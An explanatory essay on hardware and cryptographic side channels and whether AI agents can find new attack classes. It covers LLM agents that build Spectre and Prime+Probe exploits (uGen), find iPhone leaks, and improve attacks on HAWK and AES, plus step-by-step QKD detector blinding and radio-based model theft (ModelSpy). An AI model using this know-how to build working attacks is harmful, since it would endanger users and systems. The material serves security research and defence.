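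The argument also doesn't apply to every side channel. Brumley and Boneh, for example, attacked a web server without running any code on it, so a computer that runs no outside programs still needs constant-time cryptography.

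## Can AI systems discover new attack classes?

Fogh looked for Meltdown mostly in his spare time, but software can search for as long as somebody pays for the computing time. Even before language models could help with this work, software had found leaks that people had missed.

### Automated search before language models

ABSynthe, published by Ben Gras and colleagues in 2020, looks for leaks between two programs running at the same time on one processor core and competing for its circuits. It measures how much instructions slow each other down, without any knowledge of the chip's design, then searches for the sequence of instructions whose timing reveals the most about a chosen victim. On one Intel processor, it recovered a 256-bit signing key from a recording of a single signature. Researchers already knew that programs sharing a core can spy on each other this way, but they had picked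 the circuits to attack by hand.

Osiris, a tool that Daniel Weber and colleagues published in 2021, tries combinations of three short instruction sequences. The first puts part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and Osiris times the third. If leaving out the second sequence changes the timing, the second sequence must have changed the processor's state. Osiris found four side channels that nobody had described. One carried up to 1,000 bits per second between processor cores through the hardware random-number generator, without using the cache.

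Revizor (Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a real chip obeys a hardware–software contract. It generates short random programs and runs each one on many inputs. A program p and two inputs i and i′ violate the contract if

contract(p, i) = contract(p, i′) but cache(p, i) ≠ cache(p, i′),

where the first function is the contract trace and the second is what an attacker can measure in the cache. Revizor rediscovered Spectre and the kind of buffer leak behind Fallout. It also found new variants, including one in which the duration of a division determined whether a speculative read reached the cache in time.

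AutoCAT (Mulong Luo and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It treated a cache attack as a guessing game. At each step, the learner could read one of its own addresses, let the victim run, or guess the victim's secret, and correct guesses earned a reward. The learner discovered known attacks from scratch and a new one, StealthyStreamline, which evades detectors that monitor the processor's performance counters. On real processors, StealthyStreamline leaked data up to 71% faster than the best earlier attacks of its type.

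These tools made discoveries that people had not, but people had decided in advance what would count as a discovery. Osiris went furthest, because it could expose a leak in a component that nobody had suspected. It would not have found Rowhammer, though, because it measures time and doesn't check whether memory has changed. A tool like Revizor could in principle have exposed Spectre before 2018, because it can test a chip against a contract that ignores speculation and doesn't mention branch predictors. But researchers thought of testing chips this way only after Spectre gave them a reason to.

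### Rebuilding known attacks with uGen

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) found that language models often couldn't write a working Spectre attack, despite having been trained on many descriptions of it. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder for working versions of Spectre variant 1 and Prime+Probe. Without help, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and the other two models never did. In one failed program, GPT-4o had put the steps that delay the bounds check in the wrong place, so the processor finished the check before the forbidden read could begin.

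uGen splits the two attacks into 20 small parts, such as training the branch predictor. It compares failed programs with a working attack, and for each part that a model keeps getting wrong, it writes a note explaining what the part does and where it belongs. When a user later requests an attack, one agent writes the program with the help of these notes. A second agent runs the program, measures the result and sends back corrections.

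To see which of these features mattered, Dipta and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder attempt Spectre on an ARM processor ten times with each of four designs:

| Agents | Notes | Hardware measuring tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | No | 1 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 of 10 |

On an AMD processor, the full system produced working Spectre programs in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and working Prime+Probe programs in 70% to 80%. A run cost one to three dollars on average and took about four to seven minutes.

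All of these are known attacks. The notes came from working examples, and human experts had to revise six of them. The victims were small test programs that contained the weakness by design, and a Spectre run counted as a success if it recovered half the secret bytes. uGen automates the work of adapting an attack to a new machine, which used to be long and tedious for an expert. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less help.

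### Thirty-nine unreported channels on the iPhone

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, searched for previously unreported leaks using SCAgent, a system that studies what an ordinary iPhone app can learn about the user's other activities. Apple lets every app read some figures about the whole phone, such as memory and network use, and these change in characteristic ways when the user opens a particular app or website.

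In SCAgent, a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) reads Apple's documentation and proposes measurements that might reveal what a user is doing. The system then checks whether the documentation supports the idea, whether an app without special permissions could take the measurement, and whether a short trial distinguishes the user's activities at least twice as well as guessing. These checks are necessary because the model often proposes interfaces that don't exist or that an ordinary app can't use. The system feeds the reasons for each rejection into the next round of proposals.

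SCAgent found 39 measurements, across 24 system interfaces, that earlier studies had not reported. Xu and colleagues then removed every channel known from earlier work and tried to identify which of 100 apps or 100 websites a user had opened. They were right 95.0% of the time for apps and 90.1% for websites, compared with 94.1% and 93.7% for the best earlier attack. They ran most of the tests on older versions of iOS, but in a smaller test on iOS 26.4.2 they still identified 96.5% of websites and 82.0% of apps. Apple's reviewers approved a test app that posed as an audio player, but Xu and colleagues did not release the app.

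These are new channels, but they belong to a known attack class. Apple had already made some of the phone's figures less precise after earlier attacks, and it now has to extend that defence to more interfaces. The result also shows that blocking a list of known channels is a weak defence. SCAgent's prompts describe the attacker and the sort of resource to look for, so it was not designed to find a different kind of attack. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that examine caches directly, which they say would need different measurements and checks.

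*Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed its method after a failure. The agent measured the power consumption of an AES circuit that carries out all the cipher's rounds together, so noise from the other rounds obscures each one. The standard analysis found a correlation of only about 0.11 between power and data. The agent then subtracted a baseline measurement, which raised the peak correlation above 0.318 for all 16 bytes it was tracking. A correlation of that size shows a leak but does not amount to recovering the key. Cryptographers have compared power measurements in this way since the 1990s, so the method is at most a variant of a known attack.

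### Mapping an unfamiliar processor

Before attacking a new processor, researchers must work out how its predictors and caches behave. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to five agents that use the language model GLM-5.3-Flash. One designs an experiment, one reviews the design, one writes the test program, one diagnoses failures and one interprets the measurements. They work through 26 questions, such as how many return addresses the processor can predict and whether one program's branches affect predictions in another.

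Lyu and colleagues tested the system on the C910, a commercial RISC-V processor whose published design let them check many of the answers. The agents were right in 81.3% of attempts, and within five attempts they answered 15 of 16 questions correctly at least once. On a simulated processor, the figures were 83.0% and 20 of 20. A single agent doing all five jobs was right about 18% of the time on either processor. The agents also reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions for a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, but Lyu and colleagues had no independent answers to check those conclusions against.

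ProcReverser describes a chip but does not attack it. Such descriptions are useful because the same attack can work on one design and fail on another. In January 2018, the RISC-V Foundation said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown. In 2026, a separate group, Gerlach and colleagues, demonstrated several Spectre attacks on two RISC-V designs, the C910 and the P550. ProcReverser could help find other chips that are vulnerable to Spectre. But all 26 questions come from the conditions that known Spectre attacks need, and a new attack class would more likely come from a question that isn't on the list.

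### HAWK and seven-round AES

The strongest evidence that AI can invent attacks comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two improved attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Finding each one cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, could use it in an attack. They had not established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. Claude found one and used it to speed up the search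 for the key.

This reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The work still grows exponentially with key size, so the larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal.

The search took about 60 hours. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The Anthropic researcher in charge, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, mostly gave advice on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking.

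The second attack concerns AES-128, which encrypts data in ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The best earlier attacks of this kind on seven rounds stored a large table of precomputed results. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint F for these look-ups that comes out the same whatever the value v is:

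F(data, 0) = F(data, 1) = … = F(data, 255).

One look-up therefore replaces 256. Each fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other improvements make up for this. Overall, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on how you measure the running time.

Anthropic's researchers steered this search mainly by not letting the model stop. In its first runs, the model concluded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it wrote in one report that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to give up on this problem and need a lot of prompting. Later the researcher asked the model to attempt seven rounds, turned down its suggestion of an easier cipher, and repeated that the aim was a new and publishable attack. None of these messages contained a mathematical idea, but a person did the part of the research that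 involves choosing a worthwhile target and insisting on it.

Neither result endangers a system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the AES attack leaves three rounds unbroken. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages per second.

The HAWK result is easier to trust because the attack can be run from start to finish, so anyone can check whether it finds the key. The AES attack is far too demanding to run, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. The company consulted academics about both findings. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though it also published the papers and the demonstration code for HAWK.

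The attacks on HAWK and AES both contain new mathematical ideas, but neither introduces a new attack class. Cryptographers already assumed that somebody might find useful structure in HAWK's lattice, and the AES attack improves a known technique. Anthropic calls both attacks "expected results". Neither requires the kind of change to security models that followed Spectre.

### Why processors are harder to search

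The HAWK search had advantages that a search for a new attack class like Spectre would lack. The scheme's full description was public, and the model could test ideas on an ordinary computer and check a recovered key by trying it. Software bugs are similarly easy to confirm, since a memory error often crashes the program.

Commercial processor designs are secret, which leaves little data for training models, according to *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, an article by Arteris, a company that sells tools for checking chip designs. The OpenCores archive holds fewer than 900 hardware designs, while GitHub has 395 million public software repositories. Agents can make more progress when they have access to the design. *Mjolnir* (2026), for example, has agents look for flaws in open-source projects that develop the circuits and built-in software a computer relies on to start securely. Because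 the projects are open, the agents can check a suspected flaw by running it in the project's own tests.

On a finished chip, an agent has to experiment, and what it learns on one chip may not carry over to another. uGen needed a threshold to tell a cache hit from a miss, and the right value was between 180 and 270 on its Intel and AMD machines but 2 on its ARM machine, which uses a different timer. A threshold from the wrong machine makes a working attack look like a failure. When the single agent in uGen failed, it often attributed the failure to noise or the chip's defences, and it could not reliably distinguish these from its own mistakes.

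An agent can also see an effect and explain it wrongly. In one test, ProcReverser's agents reported that a simulated processor was prefetching data, or fetching it before the program reads it, when the prefetcher was switched off. They based this on a timing gap: reading memory in order took 6.91 cycles per cache line, and reading it in shuffled order took 15.78. Three rounds of changes to the test showed the same gap. Repeating the timing could not have revealed the mistake, because the agents needed to check whether data the program had not yet read was already in the cache.

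To fix this, Lyu and colleagues made the agents write down beforehand what each explanation predicts, and rejected conclusions when a planned comparison was missing. With that rule, the agents took the second measurement and got the right answer. Over all the C910 questions, the rule raised the success rate from 68.8% to 81.3%.

The lack of a clear goal is harder to fix. Researchers can test for a known attack by counting the secret bytes a program recovers, but they can't write that test for an attack nobody has thought of. Contracts offer a partial solution, because any leak outside the contract counts as a discovery, whatever its cause. A language model could propose a wider range of programs, and a tool like Revizor could reliably test them. The tool would still miss any leak that doesn't affect what it measures.

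### What has appeared since early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, found that AI had mainly sped up existing methods of attack. Much of what followed fits that finding. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the number of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code also became several times more frequent. The best-known cases involved familiar kinds of error too. The bugs behind the Apple M5 exploit belonged to known classes, and Java4Shell was a buffer overflow. Researchers found Java4Shell with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Standard's *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours*.

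The HAWK and AES attacks, which came five months after the report, are the main reason to qualify its finding, because they did more than apply an existing method faster. But they came from a developer's own research, so they don't show that criminals or spies had obtained new methods from AI.

In May 2026, the Arteris article claimed more narrowly that neither Claude Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a flaw in the class of Spectre and Meltdown. It added that they had found nothing in UEFI, the software that starts a modern computer. The second claim is out of date. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the company used an internal research model to find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. This does not contradict the claim about processors, because firmware is software, even though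 it runs beneath the operating system.

No public report since then appears to credit an AI system with a Spectre-class discovery. University groups have continued to find new attacks on speculation, including TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, credits Branch Target Reuse to VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam. The attack, made public in September, targets compilers that translate code while a program is running, such as those in web browsers. These credits don't show whether the researchers used AI, and as such help becomes routine, it will get harder to say who discovered what.

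The HAWK result gives some reason to expect that AI will eventually find a new class of attack in hardware. Earlier papers had shown what an attacker would need, and the model found the missing piece. Fogh similarly described Meltdown as a gap surrounded by published results. Arteris expects language models to be good at this kind of work because they can read far more papers, patents and lists of known chip errors than any researcher. If the next hardware class lies in such a gap, an AI system might well find it first. An attack that depends on a physical effect nobody has yet measured would be much harder to find by reading, because somebody would first have to do the experiment.

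## Which defences hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet?

Some defences limit what any attack can achieve, so unlike patches, they don't depend on somebody discovering the attack first. Time protection on seL4, for example, resets a processor component whether or not anyone knows how to leak data through it.

### What a correctness proof already excludes

A proof that a program does its job also rules out attacks its authors never considered. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a 2026 essay, explains why. Suppose somebody has proved that a program meets a specification that forbids at least one behaviour an attacker could write as code. An attacker who could make the system run their own code could produce that behaviour. The proof shows that the behaviour never happens, so the attacker cannot run their own code by any method.

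The essay gives the example of an online service that adds positive numbers, whose specification might say only that every answer is positive. An attacker who could run his own code could make the service return zero, so a proof that every answer is positive rules out every kind of code injection. Such a proof in 2006, if it covered the machine code, would have ruled out return-oriented programming a year before Shacham described it.

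The essay argues similarly that if an attacker can only overwrite some stored data, either the data didn't matter or the attacker can use them to violate the specification. This is less convincing, because the specification may permit everything that partial control allows. An attacker who can change one stored number might make the service answer 5 to 2 + 2, or return part of a secret key written as a positive number. A specification that requires the correct sum would exclude both, so protecting against small manipulations requires a more exact specification than protecting against a complete takeover.

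The argument also assumes that the machine behaves like the model, so it doesn't cover Rowhammer. According to the essay, people sometimes overlook part of what they should have specified, such as timing leaks. The essay describes such proofs as a possible way to protect AI systems, with the caveat that nobody can prove in advance how a learned component will behave. The main drawback is the labour of writing the proof, which was considerable even for a kernel as small as seL4.

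### Leakage-resilient cryptography

Constant-time code is designed around a list of what an attacker can observe, and Hertzbleed and GoFetch worked because the list was incomplete. Leakage-resilient cryptography instead assumes a limit on how much information leaks, without listing how it could leak.

Dziembowski and Pietrzak (2008), in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography in the Standard Model*, designed a stream cipher, which turns a short secret key into a long series of random-looking chunks K₁, K₂, and so on. Before the cipher computes chunk i, the attacker chooses any function fᵢ that returns at most λ bits. He then receives

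fᵢ(τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the part of the cipher's secret state that it uses in that round. The function could describe the running time, the power consumption or a measurement nobody has invented yet. The cipher is secure if Kᵢ still looks random to an attacker who has all the earlier chunks and all the earlier leaks. The total has no limit, so he may eventually collect far more bits than the state contains.

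An ordinary stream cipher can fail this test even if only one bit leaks per round, because the attacker's function can compute ahead. In round 1 he asks for the first bit of the state as it will be in round 200, in round 2 for the second bit, and so on. If the state has 128 bits, he knows all of that future state after 128 rounds. Dziembowski and Pietrzak prevented this with a method called alternating extraction. In outline:

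1. The secret state has two halves, A and B. The cipher uses A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, and leaves the other half alone.
2. In each round, it mixes the half in use down to a short string, with the previous chunk determining how the mixing works. If the attacker knows only some of the half, the short string still looks random to him.
3. Part of the short string becomes the next chunk. The cipher stretches the rest into a replacement for the half it has just used.

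In an odd round, the attacker's function takes A as input but not B, so it can't compute the following rounds. When the cipher returns to B, it mixes B in a way that nobody could have known when B last leaked, so the attacker could not have chosen to leak exactly the bits he needed.

The proof assumes that data leak only while the cipher is using them. Meltdown violates this assumption, because it can read memory that the victim isn't using. The definition also doesn't cover attackers who change the state. The proof also requires a more complicated cipher with more secret state to store.

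The main criticism is that nobody can certify the limit λ for a real device. *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions* (Standaert, Pereira and Yu, 2013) cites an attack that recorded 200,000 power measurements, totalling more than 1.5 gigabits. Each measurement had about 1,000 samples, so even one contained far more data than a 128-bit key.

Much of this data could be noise or repetition, so one can instead limit how much the leak reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the key. Standaert and colleagues consider that unrealistic too. In their simplified example, the attacker learns how many bits of the AES state are 1 after each of the ten rounds, without any noise. By their rough formula, a 128-bit key would then keep only

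128 − 10 × log₂(128) = 58

bits of uncertainty. Real attackers can't use most of this information, because they usually guess the key one byte at a time. A device may therefore resist every known attack and still leak too much for the proof to apply.

Standaert and colleagues proposed a requirement that laboratories can test. A device passes if nobody can distinguish its real measurements from imitations that a simulator produces using the wrong key. But the result again depends on the attacker's skill, because a laboratory can try only the tests it can think of, and a better attacker may think of others.

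### Leak rates, secret rotation and large secrets

A limit on leakage can also protect secrets in ordinary systems. A channel that leaks r bits per second needs n/r seconds to reveal a secret of n bits. At 12 bits per second, the best rate in the attack on Cloudflare, the times are

256 / 12 ≈ 21 seconds for a 256-bit key, and

8,000,000,000,000 / 12 ≈ 670 billion seconds, or about 21,000 years, for a terabyte.

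Slow channels can expose keys but are nearly useless for copying large collections of data. At Meltdown's top speed of 503 kilobytes per second, however, copying a terabyte takes only about 23 days.

A defender can protect a short secret by replacing it before much of it has leaked, but a schedule based on the best known attack can fail against a faster one. Suppose a company in 2021 had decided to replace its 256-bit keys every hour because the best attack on Cloudflare at the time leaked 120 bits per hour. An attacker would have learned at most 120 bits of each key, leaving 136, far too many to guess. The newer attack leaks 43,200 bits per hour and would have revealed the whole key in under half a minute.

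A limit on how fast data can leak covers unknown attacks only if it applies to every channel. The owner of a data centre can set such a limit on a network connection by slowing it down. At one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte through that connection takes more than 11 days, whichever bug the thief exploited, and somebody may notice in that time. The limit also slows down legitimate users. There is no comparable way to limit everything a processor leaks, and an attacker may be able to use several leaks at once.

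The size of the data helps only if the attacker can't achieve the same by stealing a smaller secret. If he already has an encrypted copy of the terabyte, he needs only the key, which leaks in 21 seconds. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shortcut for AI models. Companies often adapt a published model by changing only a small part of its weights, so a thief can download the rest. If the changed part is 100 megabytes, a 12-bit-per-second channel leaks it in about two years.

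Key rotation requires a safe way to deliver new keys, which must not be predictable from the old ones. It can't help with a secret built permanently into a chip, and it doesn't stop an attacker who changes data instead of reading it.

### Physical separation and ModelSpy

Keeping secrets on a computer that runs no outsider's programs also reduces leaks. Separate computers share no cache, branch predictor or memory chip, so Prime+Probe fails, and so does any future attack that needs shared hardware. The owner gives up the savings from shared machines. Disconnecting the computer from networks prevents remote timing attacks too, but the owner then has to carry files in and out by hand, and any of those files could contain malicious code.

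An isolated computer still emits radio waves. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented ModelSpy, which uses these emissions to work out the structure of an AI model running on a GPU in the next room. The GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals. When the GPU accesses its memory, the strength of these signals changes, roughly as

emission(t) = carrier(t) × memory activity(t).

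Different kinds of layer in a neural network use memory in different patterns. Xiao and colleagues trained a second network to recognise these patterns, first on records of memory use taken inside the GPU, which are easy to collect, and then on a smaller number of radio recordings.

Across five consumer GPUs, ModelSpy identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as their size with 94.0%. The antenna and receiver fit into a backpack. In tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy for layers was 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. A wall of glass, wood or concrete reduced it by about one percentage point. Accuracy dropped to about 70% on average when the GPU came from a different generation than the one used for training.

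ModelSpy recovers a network's structure but not its weights. The structure is an easier target partly because it contains far less information. Popular Science reports an estimate of about 10^70 possible combinations for a network of 100 layers with five layer types to choose from. That is about 232 bits, less than a 256-bit key, whereas the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The structure is still useful to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues used it to build a copy of the original model and designed misleading images on that copy. These images fooled the original about 20 percentage points more often than images designed on a mix of common models.

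Weights can leak through radio emissions too. Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from a small two-layer network by holding a probe just above a bare GPU chip. They also detected leakage from a language model on another GPU from a metre away, through glass, though they call that part exploratory. It would therefore be unwise to assume that distant attackers will always be limited to learning a model's structure.

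Separation works only if nobody gets close enough with a good enough receiver. In a preliminary test with a larger antenna, ModelSpy worked from over 10 metres. An owner could jam the signal, but it spreads across the frequencies Wi-Fi uses, so jamming may disrupt the office network. Running dummy models alongside the real one hides the pattern but slows the real one down. The largest models run across many GPUs, a case Xiao and colleagues left for future work.

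### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light. Its security proofs assume the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, so no future algorithm can break a QKD system that meets the assumptions of the proof.

In the standard protocol, Alice sends photons that each carry a random bit in their polarisation, the direction in which the light vibrates. For each photon she chooses at random between two encodings, one using horizontal and vertical polarisation and the other using the two diagonals. Bob measures each photon using one of the two encodings, also chosen at random. If his choice matches Alice's, he gets her bit. Otherwise his result is random. They then publicly compare their choices of encoding and keep only the bits for which the choices match.

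If Eve measures the photons and sends replacements, she picks the wrong encoding half the time. When she does, Bob gets the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep are wrong. They compare a sample, notice the errors and discard the key.

This reasoning assumes that Bob's detectors respond to single photons as the proof describes. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, showed that Eve can change how the detectors behave. A steady bright light lowers the voltage across them, and they become ordinary light sensors that react only to strong pulses. Eve then proceeds as follows:

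1. She measures Alice's photon with equipment like Bob's.
2. She sends Bob a bright pulse that carries her result and is just strong enough to trigger one detector.
3. If Bob has chosen the same encoding as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, and he records her bit.
4. If he has chosen the other encoding, half the pulse reaches each detector, and neither reacts.

In one commercial system, a pulse of 932 microwatts always triggered either detector, while 647 microwatts or less never triggered one. When Bob's measurement choice differs from Eve's, a 932-microwatt pulse splits evenly between the detectors, and the 466 microwatts reaching each is too little to trigger it. Bob records nothing, so her interception causes no errors. He loses half the bits, but normal equipment already misses so many photons that Eve can hide the loss.

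Lydersen and colleagues controlled the detectors of two commercial systems this way. They designed a complete eavesdropping device for these systems but did not build it. One manufacturer, ID Quantique, introduced countermeasures, and the other, MagiQ, said it had discontinued the model.

A patch for one attack may not stop the next. One countermeasure detected steady bright light by measuring the electric current in the detector. *Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (2020) reported that short bright pulses could blind a detector without triggering this countermeasure, although they caused some errors in the key.

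*Measurement-device-independent quantum key distribution* (Lo, Curty and Qi, 2011) describes a protocol that doesn't require trusted detectors. Alice and Bob both send photons to a relay, which measures each pair jointly and announces the result. When both use the horizontal and vertical encoding, a successful measurement means that their bits are opposite, so Bob flips his. The announcement reveals that the bits differ but not who has the 1. The eavesdropper, Eve, can even build and run the relay. If she measures the photons separately or announces false results, errors appear when Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits. Lo and colleagues therefore claimed to remove all detector side channels, "existing and yet to be discovered".

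The new protocol is still secure only if Alice and Bob prepare their photons almost correctly, or at least know how large the flaws are, and if Eve can't reach into their laboratories. Attackers can target the senders instead. *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (2025) describes an attack in which Eve shines light into Alice's laser so that the colour of each pulse depends on the bit it carries. *Deterministic QKD source robust against side-channel attacks* (2026) proposes a transmitter that would resist such leaks. Alice and Bob also need a way to confirm that their public messages come from each other.

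The drawbacks are a more difficult optical set-up and, according to *Detector-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution* (2014), a much lower rate of key production than in conventional QKD. The same paper proposed a simpler protocol that it said would be just as secure against detector attacks. The protocol had only partial security proofs, and *Insecurity of detector-device-independent quantum key distribution* (2016) showed that detector attacks worked against it.

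Lo and colleagues also considered protocols that don't require trust in either the senders or the detectors. They dismissed these protocols as impractical at the time, because such protocols needed nearly perfect detectors and would produce only about 10^-10 bits of key per pulse. At a billion pulses per second, a 256-bit key would take about 43 minutes.

*Insecurity of Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, a preprint from July 2026, claimed to break the relay protocol itself, without exploiting faulty equipment. The attack uses ordinary optical parts and detectors that can count photons. But the 2011 proof already covers any equipment Eve could put in the relay. Unless the attack violates one of the proof's assumptions about the senders, either the attack or the proof must contain a mistake.

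## Must a defender match the attacker's ability to find new attack classes?

Many of the defences in the last section hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but each rests on an assumption that somebody may learn to violate. One could conclude that the side that is better at finding such violations will always win. If so, keeping out an attacker with the best AI would require AI that is about as good.

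### The argument for parity

The argument has five steps:

1. Defenders close each attack class once they know about it.
2. Over time, the only classes left open are ones that defenders don't know.
3. A more capable attacker can find more of these unknown classes.
4. An attacker who finds an open class can use it until the defender has found and repaired it.
5. The defender therefore stays safe only by finding each class at least as early as the attacker, which takes about the same capability.

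The repairs to Spectre variant 2 fit this pattern fairly well, since researchers got around retpolines, then saferet, and so on. But the first four steps don't establish the fifth, which also requires an endless supply of undiscovered attack classes.

### A model with three sets

Let P be the set of attack classes that would work against a system if nothing stopped them. Let C(d) be the set of classes that the system's design blocks or that a defender of capability d has found and fixed. Let F(a) be the set of classes that an attacker of capability a can find and carry out. The attacker can succeed if some class is in both P and F(a) but not in C(d).

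Security has a capability threshold if one fixed level d* is enough against every attacker:

F(a) ∩ P ⊆ C(d*) for every a.

If there is no such level, d has to keep rising as a rises, and the defender needs capability parity.

For example, suppose a system has three attack classes, with difficulties 2, 5 and 9. An attacker at level a can use any class of difficulty a or less, and a defender at level d closes any class of difficulty d or less. A defender at level 5 is safe only from attackers below level 9. Level 9 is the lowest level at which a defender is safe from every attacker.

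The design can lower that threshold. If the hardest class is a leak through some processor component, and the kernel resets that component whenever it switches programs, only the classes at 2 and 5 remain. The threshold then drops to 5, even if no defender could have discovered the leak.

Now suppose the difficulties continue without end: 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and so on. Every defender then loses to some attacker. This can happen even if each chip has only a few attack classes, because manufacturers keep adding features such as the prefetcher in Apple's M1.

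A threshold is therefore most plausible for a simple system that rarely changes, and parity for a processor that gets new speed optimisations every year. Nobody knows how hard attack classes are to find in general, since the historical record contains only the ones people have found. But a system's owner has some influence over which case applies, because he can choose simpler hardware.

### How the balance changes with investment

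In the model, a level 9 defender finds everything that a level 9 attacker finds. Real searches depend partly on luck, so two equally skilled teams will find different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined what happens in this situation when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises their finding that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

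A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The attacker and defender are equally capable in every row of the table, but the attacker's advantage grows at first and then almost disappears. Matching the attacker's ability is therefore not enough in the middle of the table, though it is nearly enough at the bottom. Once a defender finds all 100 flaws, even a more capable attacker cannot find one that the defender has missed.

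The table is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides rent the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, as people who had read the same papers did with Meltdown. The assumption that the number of flaws is finite matters more. It holds for the bugs in a program that nobody changes, but Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing and that even repairs can introduce flaws. Nobody has shown that the number of attack classes is small enough to exhaust.

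Anthropic expects software security to move towards the bottom of the table. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program random input and watch for crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, because defenders will be able to fix bugs before they release code. In the short run, they think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case.

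Anthropic's own tests show how abrupt the transition can be. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, the model did so 181 times. Many defenders could also afford to search for flaws this way. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than 20,000 dollars and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old.

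Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the optimistic forecast. The forecast is still reasonable for the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss, which are mostly memory errors. Fuzzers are weaker evidence about new attack classes, because they helped defenders by finding more bugs of kinds that programmers already understood.

### Attackers with cheaper options

Steps 1 and 2 describe defenders who have already dealt with everything they know about. Few organisations are close to that. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. An attacker facing such a company can use an old bug, a stolen password or a convincing email.

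Many of these companies have avoided attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. An attack that costs 5,000 dollars in expert labour and would bring in 2,000 isn't worth carrying out. If AI reduces the cost to 500 dollars, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defences are no worse and the attacker has discovered nothing new.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, lists speed, scale, scope and sophistication as the ways AI agents could outdo human attackers, and argues that excelling at any one of them would be enough. New attack classes mainly require sophistication.

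So, at least for now, a more capable attacker does not win chiefly through new attack classes. Defenders still need to keep up, however. Murphy and Stone argue that a company which only catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow, because attackers with AI will develop exploits sooner. But keeping up here means installing updates quickly and replacing old software, which takes money and organisation more than a talent for discovering new attacks. There may even be a speed of updating that is fast enough. If every computer installed a correct patch within an hour of its release, attackers would gain little from reading the patch to learn about the bug.

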